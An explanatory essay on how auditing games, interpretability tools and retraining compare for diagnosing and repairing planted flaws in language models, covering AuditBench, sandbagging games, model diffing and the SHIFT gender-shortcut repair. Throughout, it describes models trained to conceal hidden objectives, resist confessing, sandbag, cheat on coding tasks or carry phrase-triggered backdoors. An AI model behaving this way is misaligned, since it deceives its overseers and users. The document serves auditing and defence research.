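In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and other people or AI agents try to work out what it is. Nobody has to fix the model, so these games can show how much effort diagnosis takes, but not how much more is needed to fix the problem.

Auditing games are incomplete even as tests of diagnosis. An investigator usually succeeds by describing the behaviour in words, for example "approves any refund request that mentions the March memo". A retraining team can start collecting examples from that description, but a team that plans to edit the weights still has to find where in the model the behaviour sits, unless the tool that revealed it also located it. Two teams that do equally well in an auditing game may therefore have different amounts of work left.

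### Human teams and equal days

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential auditing game with human investigators (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators discovered it. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which autoencoder entries were active.

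A score of three out of four is hard to convert into an amount of investigators' time. Each team provides only one result, which reflects the people as well as their tools. If a team with autoencoders succeeds and a team without them fails, the first team may have had better investigators.

Giving every team the same number of days doesn't equalise their budgets, because teams differ in size. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, the investigating team had three or four members and 160 person-hours for its longest phase, or 40 to 53 hours each. A team of eight with the same number of days would have had at least twice the labour. A limit in person-hours corrects for team size but not for differences in skill.

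Access can matter more than either. Suppose two teams have three days to find the backdoor in the shop's refund chatbot. The team with the training data could list every conversation in which the chatbot approved a refund against the shop's rules, and might notice the phrase "per the March memo" within an hour. The team that can only chat with the model might never type that phrase. The result would show how useful the training data is, but very little about either team's methods.

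Organisers could give every team the same access and vary one tool at a time, or have the teams exchange tools between rounds. Both designs need many teams or many models, because people who have learned the answer can't investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason to use AI agents instead.

### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The stronger method, KTO, uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations give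 four models for each behaviour.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model and set the suspect model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In most settings it also had one extra tool. The agent worked until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), excluding tool output. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in every setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

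| Extra tool | Inspects internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (default agent) | No | 35.5% |
| Three simple prompting tools, tested separately | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |
| Four other internal tools, average | Yes | about 38–39% |

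The last figure is an estimate from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of model. The four tools are sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would make likely if they went straight to the output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

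The prompting tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has it write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes many varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results.

User sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, could be particularly useful against backdoors. One of the behaviours is to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The default agent rarely found it, and none of the internal tools helped. With user sampling, the model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Someone investigating the refund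 chatbot could have it write customers' messages and watch for an odd phrase.

These results favour prompting over inspection, but the difference depends heavily on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Asking a model to continue a document is a natural way to recover what it learned from documents.

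The internal tools also did best on document-trained models that had received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On both groups with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. An extra tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Honesty-steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following these false leads.

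### What the token limit leaves out

The limit of 25,000 tokens covers only the agent's own writing. One call to a scaffolded tool can produce 100 replies from the suspect model, each up to 128 tokens long. Those replies can total 12,800 tokens, about half the agent's allowance, but they don't count toward the limit. The tokens that the second language model writes to produce the 100 inputs don't count either.

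The simple prompting tools were no better than chat alone, while their scaffolded versions added at least 16 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from this uncounted work, but some comes from correcting the agent's poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, the agent never called it. Giving the default agent the same total computation would help separate the two explanations.

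The internal tools also use computation that isn't counted. The autoencoder tool analyses 50 prompts, takes the 50 strongest entries at each token, and uses Haiku twice to filter out noise. The activation oracle answers five times for every token. For the Petri tool, the researchers generated about 318 conversations per model in advance, and another language model graded each one. Building such tools takes additional work.

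These omissions affect both sides, so correcting for them wouldn't necessarily favour inspection. They do mean that 58.0% and 35.5% are success rates for unequal amounts of work. A repair contest should count every call to every model, including calls an investigator makes through a tool.

AuditBench also doesn't count the work of checking an agent's ten guesses. Someone repairing the model doesn't know which guess is right, and must test them or risk fixing a behaviour the model never had. An agent that names the behaviour in its first guess is more useful than one that names it in its tenth, but AuditBench scores them equally.

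### Analysis after the reveal

Investigators often go back to a model after learning the answer to see whether another method would have worked. In the sandbagging game, they tried several new techniques then, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that such success is not strong evidence that the team could have won using those techniques.

One missed model, Oak, shows why. It underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges. Later analysis suggested that training it on a correct solution to one of these challenges would probably have exposed it, but the team ran out of time before it could try this on any model. During the game, the team had 21 combinations of model and test to consider and no way of knowing which deserved its remaining hours. Afterwards, the researchers knew where to look, and they could keep adjusting a method until it gave the answer they already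 knew was right.

Developers can also use knowledge of the answer before the game begins. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. They chose settings such as steering strength by checking whether the output contained evidence of the known behaviour. This is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but a clean test would leave those 12 models out.

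The headline figures appear to include the development behaviours. The paper counts 64 runs for each of two of the six, which is 16 on each of the four versions, and it mentions no exclusion. Its main example of autoencoders helping is also a development model, one that is sceptical of AI regulation. The tool raised the agent's success on that model from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

The overlap probably doesn't explain the best prompting tool's lead. Even if scaffolded text completion had succeeded in every run on the 12 development models and the default agent had failed in every one, the tool would still have been ahead on the other 44 models, by 46.5% to 45.2%. This calculation doesn't cover the 12 other models with the same six behaviours, where tuning might also have given the tool some advantage.

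Knowledge of the answer also leaked into the audit in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). The auditor was uninformed, because it had to identify a hidden behaviour without a list of candidates. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the true behaviour to choose which saved version of each model it audited, picking the one that confessed to that behaviour most often.

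### An agent that compares two models

Inspection did much better in an experiment where investigators had the original model as well as the altered one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had undergone fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. They trained 20 of these themselves on false facts, for example about baking cakes, and took the other 13 from other researchers. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after this fine-tuning, and calculated

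**average difference = average over all texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)**

for each of the first five token positions. The texts had nothing to do with the purpose of the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed it. Translated into words, the difference for the cake-baking model gave terms such as "Culinary". Adding the difference to the activations made the model write about baking when somebody had asked for a joke about a barista.

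The researchers gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5. Other agents received no results from inside the models, only the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Each agent also had an interaction budget, where one interaction meant sending a prompt to both models. A grader then scored each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Interactions allowed | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
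|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Testing several budgets makes this result more informative than a comparison at one budget. The agent with activation differences did better with no interactions than the prompting agent did with 50, so giving the prompting agent a moderately larger budget would probably not have closed the gap.

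The interaction budget doesn't count the computation used to process the web texts, but the amount is modest. Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts comes to 50,000 tokens per model, while 50 answers of 500 tokens would come to 25,000. Finding a suitable steering strength, with another language model checking that the text still makes sense, takes additional computation.

A bigger limitation is the need for the original model. Both kinds of agent could chat with it, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but many real investigators don't have it. An exact match isn't essential, though. In a test on ten of the models, the agents did about as well when the researchers replaced the original with an earlier version that hadn't yet been trained as a chat assistant.

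The prompting agents also had no scaffolding, and AuditBench shows how much scaffolding can improve prompting. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences between two models performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. The gap between 91% and 39% is therefore strong evidence against simple prompting, but weaker evidence against prompting in general.

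### How the planting method changes the result

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are clear because the fine-tuning data are narrow. If every example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. When they mixed in one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary chat training left almost no trace.

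Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of the planting method more systematically. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. Still, the success of the internal tools varied greatly between the resulting models, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret.

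Activation oracles led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time on these models. The researchers then trained new models of a different design to imitate the first models' answers. These showed the same behaviours about as often, but the rate of correct identification fell to 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on one model design, it made identification substantially harder twice, substantially easier twice, and changed little in the other four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, and the reason isn't clear.

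If planting a bias also damages the model, an auditing result partly measures that damage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a medical question-answering model, one of which made it prefer low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Among models with the racial bias, internal tools revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical ability.

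Behaviours that nobody planted may be even harder to investigate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviours that arose in response to ordinary prompts. For instance, one model misread a short program because of the program's parameter names. The researchers asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words than it did by reading the conversation alone, even after the researchers tried to get it to use the tools better. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

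The agents in that study could only read activations, since changing the prompt would have revealed the answer, and predicting an edit's effect is a different task from discovering an unknown flaw. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that success with planted behaviours carries over to flaws that arise by accident. A contest that plants every flaw the same way could easily make inspection look more capable than it is.

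### What the auditor is told

A few sentences of information can help an investigation more than many hours of work. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied automated auditors that invent situations to provoke bad behaviour. Every auditor had 60 turns and knew which behaviour to look for. Some also received records of the suspect model taking a related test. With these records, the average score for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) rose in all four pairings of auditor and suspect model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

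The records mattered less than expected. They came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. Presumably the auditors learned from it what kind of task would lead a model to cheat. Giving auditors a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study.

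Investigators can also be uninformed to different degrees. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and left eight models clean. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, and nobody told it that some models had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the median audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

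However, the prompt listed the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted. A script written with the same knowledge found all 24 flaws. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the AI would find a kind of flaw that the prompt didn't list, which is what a held-out flaw family tests.

It also reveals false alarms on clean models, which AuditBench can't measure because all its models have a planted behaviour. In 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem. Many of its reports described small irregularities that really were in the models, but 15% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find. When given a model with no planted behaviour, the auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only about half the time. In a repair contest,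 each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary edit.

### Hours, turns, tokens and money

The experiments limit their investigators in very different units, and each limit leaves something out.

| Experiment | Limit | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 160 person-hours, then 80 | Preparation before the models arrived |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 25,000 tokens written by the agent | Tool outputs and calls to other language models |
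| Minder and colleagues | 0, 5 or 50 prompts to both models | Analysis of activations |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 turns and 40,000 tokens | The actual cost of running each tool |

Hours are a suitable measure of people's effort, but not of agents' effort, because an organisation can run a hundred agents at once. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Counting turns gives a short question the same weight as a long analysis.

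Wang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by counting requests for internal tools against the auditor's limit of 15 turns. Each request used two turns, which left fewer for other questions. The auditor also received some internal readings without using any turns, along with ten examples of the biased answers. The two-turn figure is arbitrary, and a different one might change which tools look worthwhile, but using a figure that readers can see is better than not counting the tools at all.

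Money is the best common unit when one side uses people and the other uses agents. Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete investigation of one odd behaviour, including 5 to 15 experiments with altered prompts, cost about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus. A cheaper model produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. At $100 an hour, the 160 person-hours of the sandbagging game would cost $16,000, enough for at least 8,000 investigations with Opus. The tasks are far from equivalent, since the human team had to judge five models that others had designed to deceive it. Even so, equal budgets in money would let agents make a very large number of attempts.

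Measuring budgets in money also has drawbacks, because prices change and a laboratory that runs its own models pays less than an outsider. Organisers should also publish the number of hours, tokens and model calls, so that others can recalculate the cost later. They should limit the number of final answers too, since otherwise the side with the cheaper agent could find the right one by submitting thousands of guesses.

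### What changes when agents do the diagnosis

The main benefit of agents is that organisers can repeat the game, which they can't do with human teams who already know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found partway through that an average of about 11% of the examples in their KTO training datasets were faulty, which had taught some models to invent replies from the user. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

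Repeated runs also show how much the results vary by chance, though 16 runs per model still leave a lot of noise. If the agent succeeds on a model half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of runs describe these 56 models far more precisely, but they predict results on new behaviours less reliably because the sample included only 14 behaviours. In the study by Liu and Yang, the three runs on each flawed model either all succeeded or all failed, so its 72 runs provide about as much information as 24 runs, one per model.

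A result from one agent may not hold for another. On one AuditBench model, which cheats on impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed the clue. But better agents may not benefit more from inspection. Karvonen and colleagues saw no benefit from internal tools with agents from three companies, and Minder and colleagues found that activation differences helped a weaker agent even more than a strong one.

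Agents don't remember earlier runs, but they can still learn the answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data, so future language models may be trained on descriptions of the 14 behaviours. An agent built on such a model would no longer be fully uninformed, even if it were told nothing during the game. Organisers who want to reuse a contest for several years will need to keep some planted flaws secret.

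## Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier: what failure examples are worth

An auditing game starts with a model and no examples of its failures. Developers often do have an example, because someone has complained about an answer, and they have to stop the model from giving others like it. Such examples can make a repair much easier, so the organisers of a fair contest have to decide who gets them. Researchers have repaired a gender shortcut in a classifier of professions both with and without failure examples, which makes it a good case for estimating their value.

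The classifier reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It can therefore do very well in training by relying on gender, but then fail on biographies of female professors and male nurses, which are called counterexamples below.

### How SHIFT works

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built this case from Bias in Bios, a public dataset of biographies labelled with profession and gender. Their "ambiguous set" contained only male professors and female nurses. Their "balanced set" contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained a linear classifier on its activations using the ambiguous set. They then repaired the classifier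 with a method called SHIFT:

1. Find the features that the classifier uses. A feature here is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.
2. Have a person judge which of these features are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set, with those features still at zero.

For the first step, Marks and colleagues measured each feature's importance as

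**effect = error with the feature set to zero − error with the feature left alone**

The dictionaries are too large to test every feature, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They kept 67 features with large effects. For each one, they read the passages where it was most active and checked which words became more or less likely without it. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

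The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows the percentage of biographies where the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Used labels from the balanced set? | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
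| SHIFT | No | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | No | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | Yes | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | Yes | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | Yes | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two accuracy columns are enough to work out how well each classifier did on the counterexamples:

**accuracy on counterexamples = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50**

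The original classifier was right about 24.5% of the counterexamples and 99.3% of the other biographies. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were 91.1% and 95.1%.

The concept bottleneck is simpler and also avoids the balanced set. It measures how similar a biography's activations are to those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies the biography from the 20 similarity scores. The two skylines use gender labels on the balanced set to decide which 55 features or neurons to remove. The feature skyline was meant to show how good the choice of features could be, but SHIFT did better on the worst group. The researchers tried to run SHIFT on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

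The oracle is a linear classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on the balanced set. Half of its training biographies were counterexamples, and all were labelled with the correct profession. Its accuracy shows how well blind retraining can work with plenty of failure examples. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's overall accuracy and came within three points of its accuracy on the worst group, without using any labelled counterexamples.

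Failure examples may be worth more than three points, because SHIFT had two resources that the oracle lacked: human judgement of 67 features, and autoencoders trained on about 2 billion tokens of general text. The people who judged the features had created the shortcut, so they knew it was gender. Someone who didn't know this would probably have become suspicious on finding so many features for pronouns and women's names, but the experiment did not test this.

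### Deleting the gendered words

Someone who knows that the shortcut is gender has an easier option, which requires no autoencoder and no judging of features. Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new linear classifier on the ambiguous set. The classifier scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

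Hua also found that much of SHIFT's effect came from features that respond to particular words. Removing only the ten features at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context, gave 72.3% on the worst group. Removing all 55 features gave 76.0%, and removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

SHIFT could expose a shortcut nobody had noticed, which would be a real advantage over deleting words, since that requires knowing what to delete. But if SHIFT works here mainly because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may also fail where deleting words fails. Hua concludes that the dataset is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method, and suggests trying it on concepts that matter for safety, such as separating sycophancy from correctness.

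Hua's simple baseline scored 93.7% with a classifier trained on activations from layer 1 of Pythia, but 86.5% with layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used. If a developer picked the layer by comparing scores on the balanced set, the baseline would be using failure examples too.

### SHIFT on larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two larger Google models. They also tested their own variant, CircuitLasso, which finds important features by fitting a regression that uses as few features as possible. A person still identifies which of those features are related to gender. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

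| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

With retraining, SHIFT beat the concept bottleneck by 21 points on the smallest model and by 6 on the middle one, but was a point behind on the largest. A list of 20 keywords was then as good as inspecting the model, and both did about as well as training on the balanced set. On the Gemma models, SHIFT also depended much more on its last step, retraining on the ambiguous set. The classifier performed poorly on the worst group after the features were removed, and retraining restored its performance.

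On the largest model, CircuitLasso ran in 107 seconds and SHIFT in 908. Neither figure includes the time a person spends interpreting features. Suppose a person spends two minutes judging each selected feature. SHIFT selected 71 features on that model and CircuitLasso 59, so judging them would take 142 and 118 minutes. CircuitLasso would then save 13 minutes of computing and 24 minutes of judging, so the number of features matters more to the budget than the runtime does.

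Removing features can also have unwanted effects on a different kind of task. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed bias-related features from Gemma-2-9B, which reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. But on a task about people's level of education, removing features chosen by the same method increased overall bias.

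### SAEBench's version of the task

Most follow-ups have used SHIFT to compare autoencoders, which requires many more repairs than a person can judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated that judgment, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the automated version as one of eight tests in *SAEBench*, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. The test covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories, with whether a review is positive as the shortcut.

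Instead of asking a person, SAEBench trains a probe on labels for the shortcut, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to the probe's answer. The number removed ranges from 5 to 500. The score is

**(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)**

On the figures from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

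Automation makes large comparisons possible. SAEBench covers more than 200 autoencoders, and its main results come from removing 20 features each time. Judging these by hand for eight pairs of classes and 200 autoencoders would require 32,000 judgements. The automated test takes about six minutes per autoencoder, after 22 minutes of preparation. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders.

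SHIFT was originally meant to work without labels that separate gender from profession, but the automated test relies on them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) made a similar change, replacing the person with the feature skyline and trying to remove between 1 and 200 features on the balanced set. Both tests are reasonable ways to measure whether an autoencoder gives gender its own features, but they don't show whether inspecting a model can replace failure examples, because they use labels that would also allow ordinary retraining.

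### What retraining methods need to know

Blind retraining methods for removing shortcuts also differ greatly in the labels they use. Group-robust training needs the most. It divides the training data into groups, such as female professors and male nurses, and adjusts the model to minimise

**the highest average error of any group**

This requires a group label for every training example.

Last-layer retraining trains only a network's final layer, using a balanced set that can be much smaller than the original training data. The oracle is close to this method, except that Pythia had never been trained on the ambiguous set. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) write in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that changing only the last layer is often remarkably effective but sometimes not enough. Wong's lecture notes *Interventions* (2022) describe a case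 where it fell short. A model that predicts age from photographs had learned to associate women with youth and men with old age. Fine-tuning the last layer on a small, perfectly balanced set left the model biased. Training all the layers reduced the bias further but did not remove it without enough data.

Just Train Twice needs no group labels during training. A developer trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. If the first model has learned a shortcut, many of its errors will be counterexamples to it.

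Whitening, the method that Holstege and colleagues study, uses even less information. Training usually penalises a classifier for large weights, and they show that the penalty is proportional to

**sum over directions of (reliance on the direction)² / (variance of the activations along it)**

A classifier incurs little penalty for relying on a high-variance direction. In the simulation, the shortcut had 25 times the variance of the real signal. Whitening removes the shortcut's advantage by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. After whitening, the classifier was almost perfect, even on the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples.

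| Method | To carry out the repair | To choose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training | Group labels for all training data | Usually group labels |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced set, which takes group labels to build | Usually group labels |
| Just Train Twice | No group labels | Group labels for a validation set |
| Whitening | No group labels | No group labels |
| Deleting words | A description of the shortcut | Not needed if the layer is fixed in advance |
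| SHIFT | A person's judgement of features | A threshold for keeping features |

Methods without group labels may still depend on counterexamples in the training data. In the simulation by Holstege and colleagues, about 10% of the 1,000 training examples break the pattern. Nobody has to identify these counterexamples, but they are in the data with correct labels. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) likewise look for informative examples with and without the shortcut, and can then train on as little as 10% of the data.

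The ambiguous set has no counterexamples. Just Train Twice might still find errors in it, but none would be a female professor or a male nurse. Nothing in the labels favours profession over gender, so the preference has to come from outside them. In SHIFT it comes from the person who judges the features, and in the concept bottleneck from whoever chooses the keywords. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the related point that any method for removing unknown shortcuts has to assume something about the bias.

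### Labels used only to choose settings

Just Train Twice has at least two settings, the length of the first training run and the extra weight given to errors. Developers usually choose them by testing several combinations on a validation set with group labels. This use of the labels can determine whether the repair works.

Suppose 5% of the biographies in a validation set are counterexamples, and a developer has trained two candidates:

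| Candidate | Accuracy on ordinary biographies | Accuracy on counterexamples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 96.1% |
| B | 95% | 85% | 94.5% |

A developer without group labels sees only the last column and picks A. A developer with group labels can pick B, which more than doubles the accuracy on counterexamples. Neither used group labels in training. Choosing among 20 candidates conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits about the labels, and here one bit was enough.

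A similar problem arose in research on models that must work on a new kind of data, such as sketches instead of photographs. Researchers had used different rules for choosing settings and often did not state them clearly. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a benchmark, DomainBed, and compared methods under the same explicit rules. Ordinary training with careful tuning did about as well as methods designed for the problem. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly mark any result whose settings were chosen using data from the test domain.

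The same rule makes sense for model repair. A side that receives scores on failure examples while choosing between candidates has access to failure examples, even if it never trains on them. This also applies to an interpretability team that uses such scores to decide how many features to remove. Marks and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not choosing the classifier's training settings to make SHIFT look good.

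### Five levels of access

It helps to state exactly what each side receives. The levels below use the shop's refund chatbot as the example.

| Level | What the side receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the flaw | The chatbot and some ordinary conversations |
| 1 | The fact that a flaw exists | "Someone has tampered with this chatbot" |
| 2 | A description | "A certain phrase makes it approve refunds" |
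| 3 | Failing inputs | Requests that it wrongly approved |
| 4 | Failing inputs with correct outputs | The same requests with the replies it should have given |

Deleting gendered words requires level 2, while the oracle had level 4. Under Anti-BAD's planned rules, entrants would receive poisoned examples during practice. In Li and colleagues' vision study, both sides had level 4 because they had labelled images from the failing system.

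A higher level isn't always more useful. A one-sentence description of the gender shortcut was enough to reach 89.2% on the worst group, but two or three labelled counterexamples probably would not have been. The rule therefore has to include the number of examples. The effort needed to go from level 3 to level 4 also varies widely. Anyone can read a biography and see that the person is a nurse, but correcting a decision about radiotherapy may take a specialist.

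Organisers should also state the level of access separately for building a repair, choosing its settings and testing it. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels to build the repair, but it does need them to choose the settings. Under a rule that covers only training data, the method would count as having no access to group labels.

### Should blind retraining get failure examples?

The main reason to provide failure examples is that developers usually learn of a flaw by seeing the model fail, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. A competent engineer would train on those failures, so a comparison that withheld them would test an unrealistically weak form of retraining.

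Failure examples can also help the interpretability side. A team can compare a few wrongly approved requests with refused ones, which may reveal the phrase quickly. This is a good reason to give the examples to both sides.

The failures developers hear about are not a random sample. Customers complain when a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, but they have little reason to complain when it wrongly approves one. Retraining on reported failures could therefore fix only the reported form of a flaw. Organisers can check for this by making sure the sealed test includes forms of the flaw that differ from the examples they handed out.

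The argument against providing failure examples is that none may be available for the most worrying flaws. Someone who plants a backdoor tries to keep anyone from triggering it by accident. Marks and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, the examples of each class come from a different source, so the data contain no counterexamples. In the other, people train an AI system by rewarding answers they approve of. Approval and good behaviour may then coincide throughout training, while the overseers cannot recognise the cases where they differ. A comparison that gives retrainers failure examples would therefore assume away the hardest part of the problem.

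Supporters of retraining can answer that the lack of failure examples hurts inspection too. Without them, a team that edits the model can't tell whether an edit worked and has no good way to choose between two edits. This is a problem in practice, but less of one in a contest, because the organisers planted the flaw and can keep failure examples for the sealed test. Retraining can also help at level 0. SEAM, for example, removed backdoors from image classifiers using only a few clean examples.

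Each argument is right about different situations, so a contest with a single access level can't show which is right in general. Organisers could run it once with failure examples for both sides and once with none for either. If inspection wins only without the examples, its value is as a substitute for them, and depends on how much work it would take to find them.

### The cost of finding a failure

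If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the number of random inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

rounded up. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995.

| Failure rate | Inputs for a 95% chance of one failure | Average number of inputs for 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
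| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

Running the model on these inputs may take little compute, but someone also has to recognise the failures. At 30 seconds per answer, a person needs about 25 hours to check 2,995 answers and 833 hours to check 100,000. A language model could do the first pass. If it caught all 100 failures among 100,000 answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, a person would have 1,099 answers to check, which would take about nine hours.

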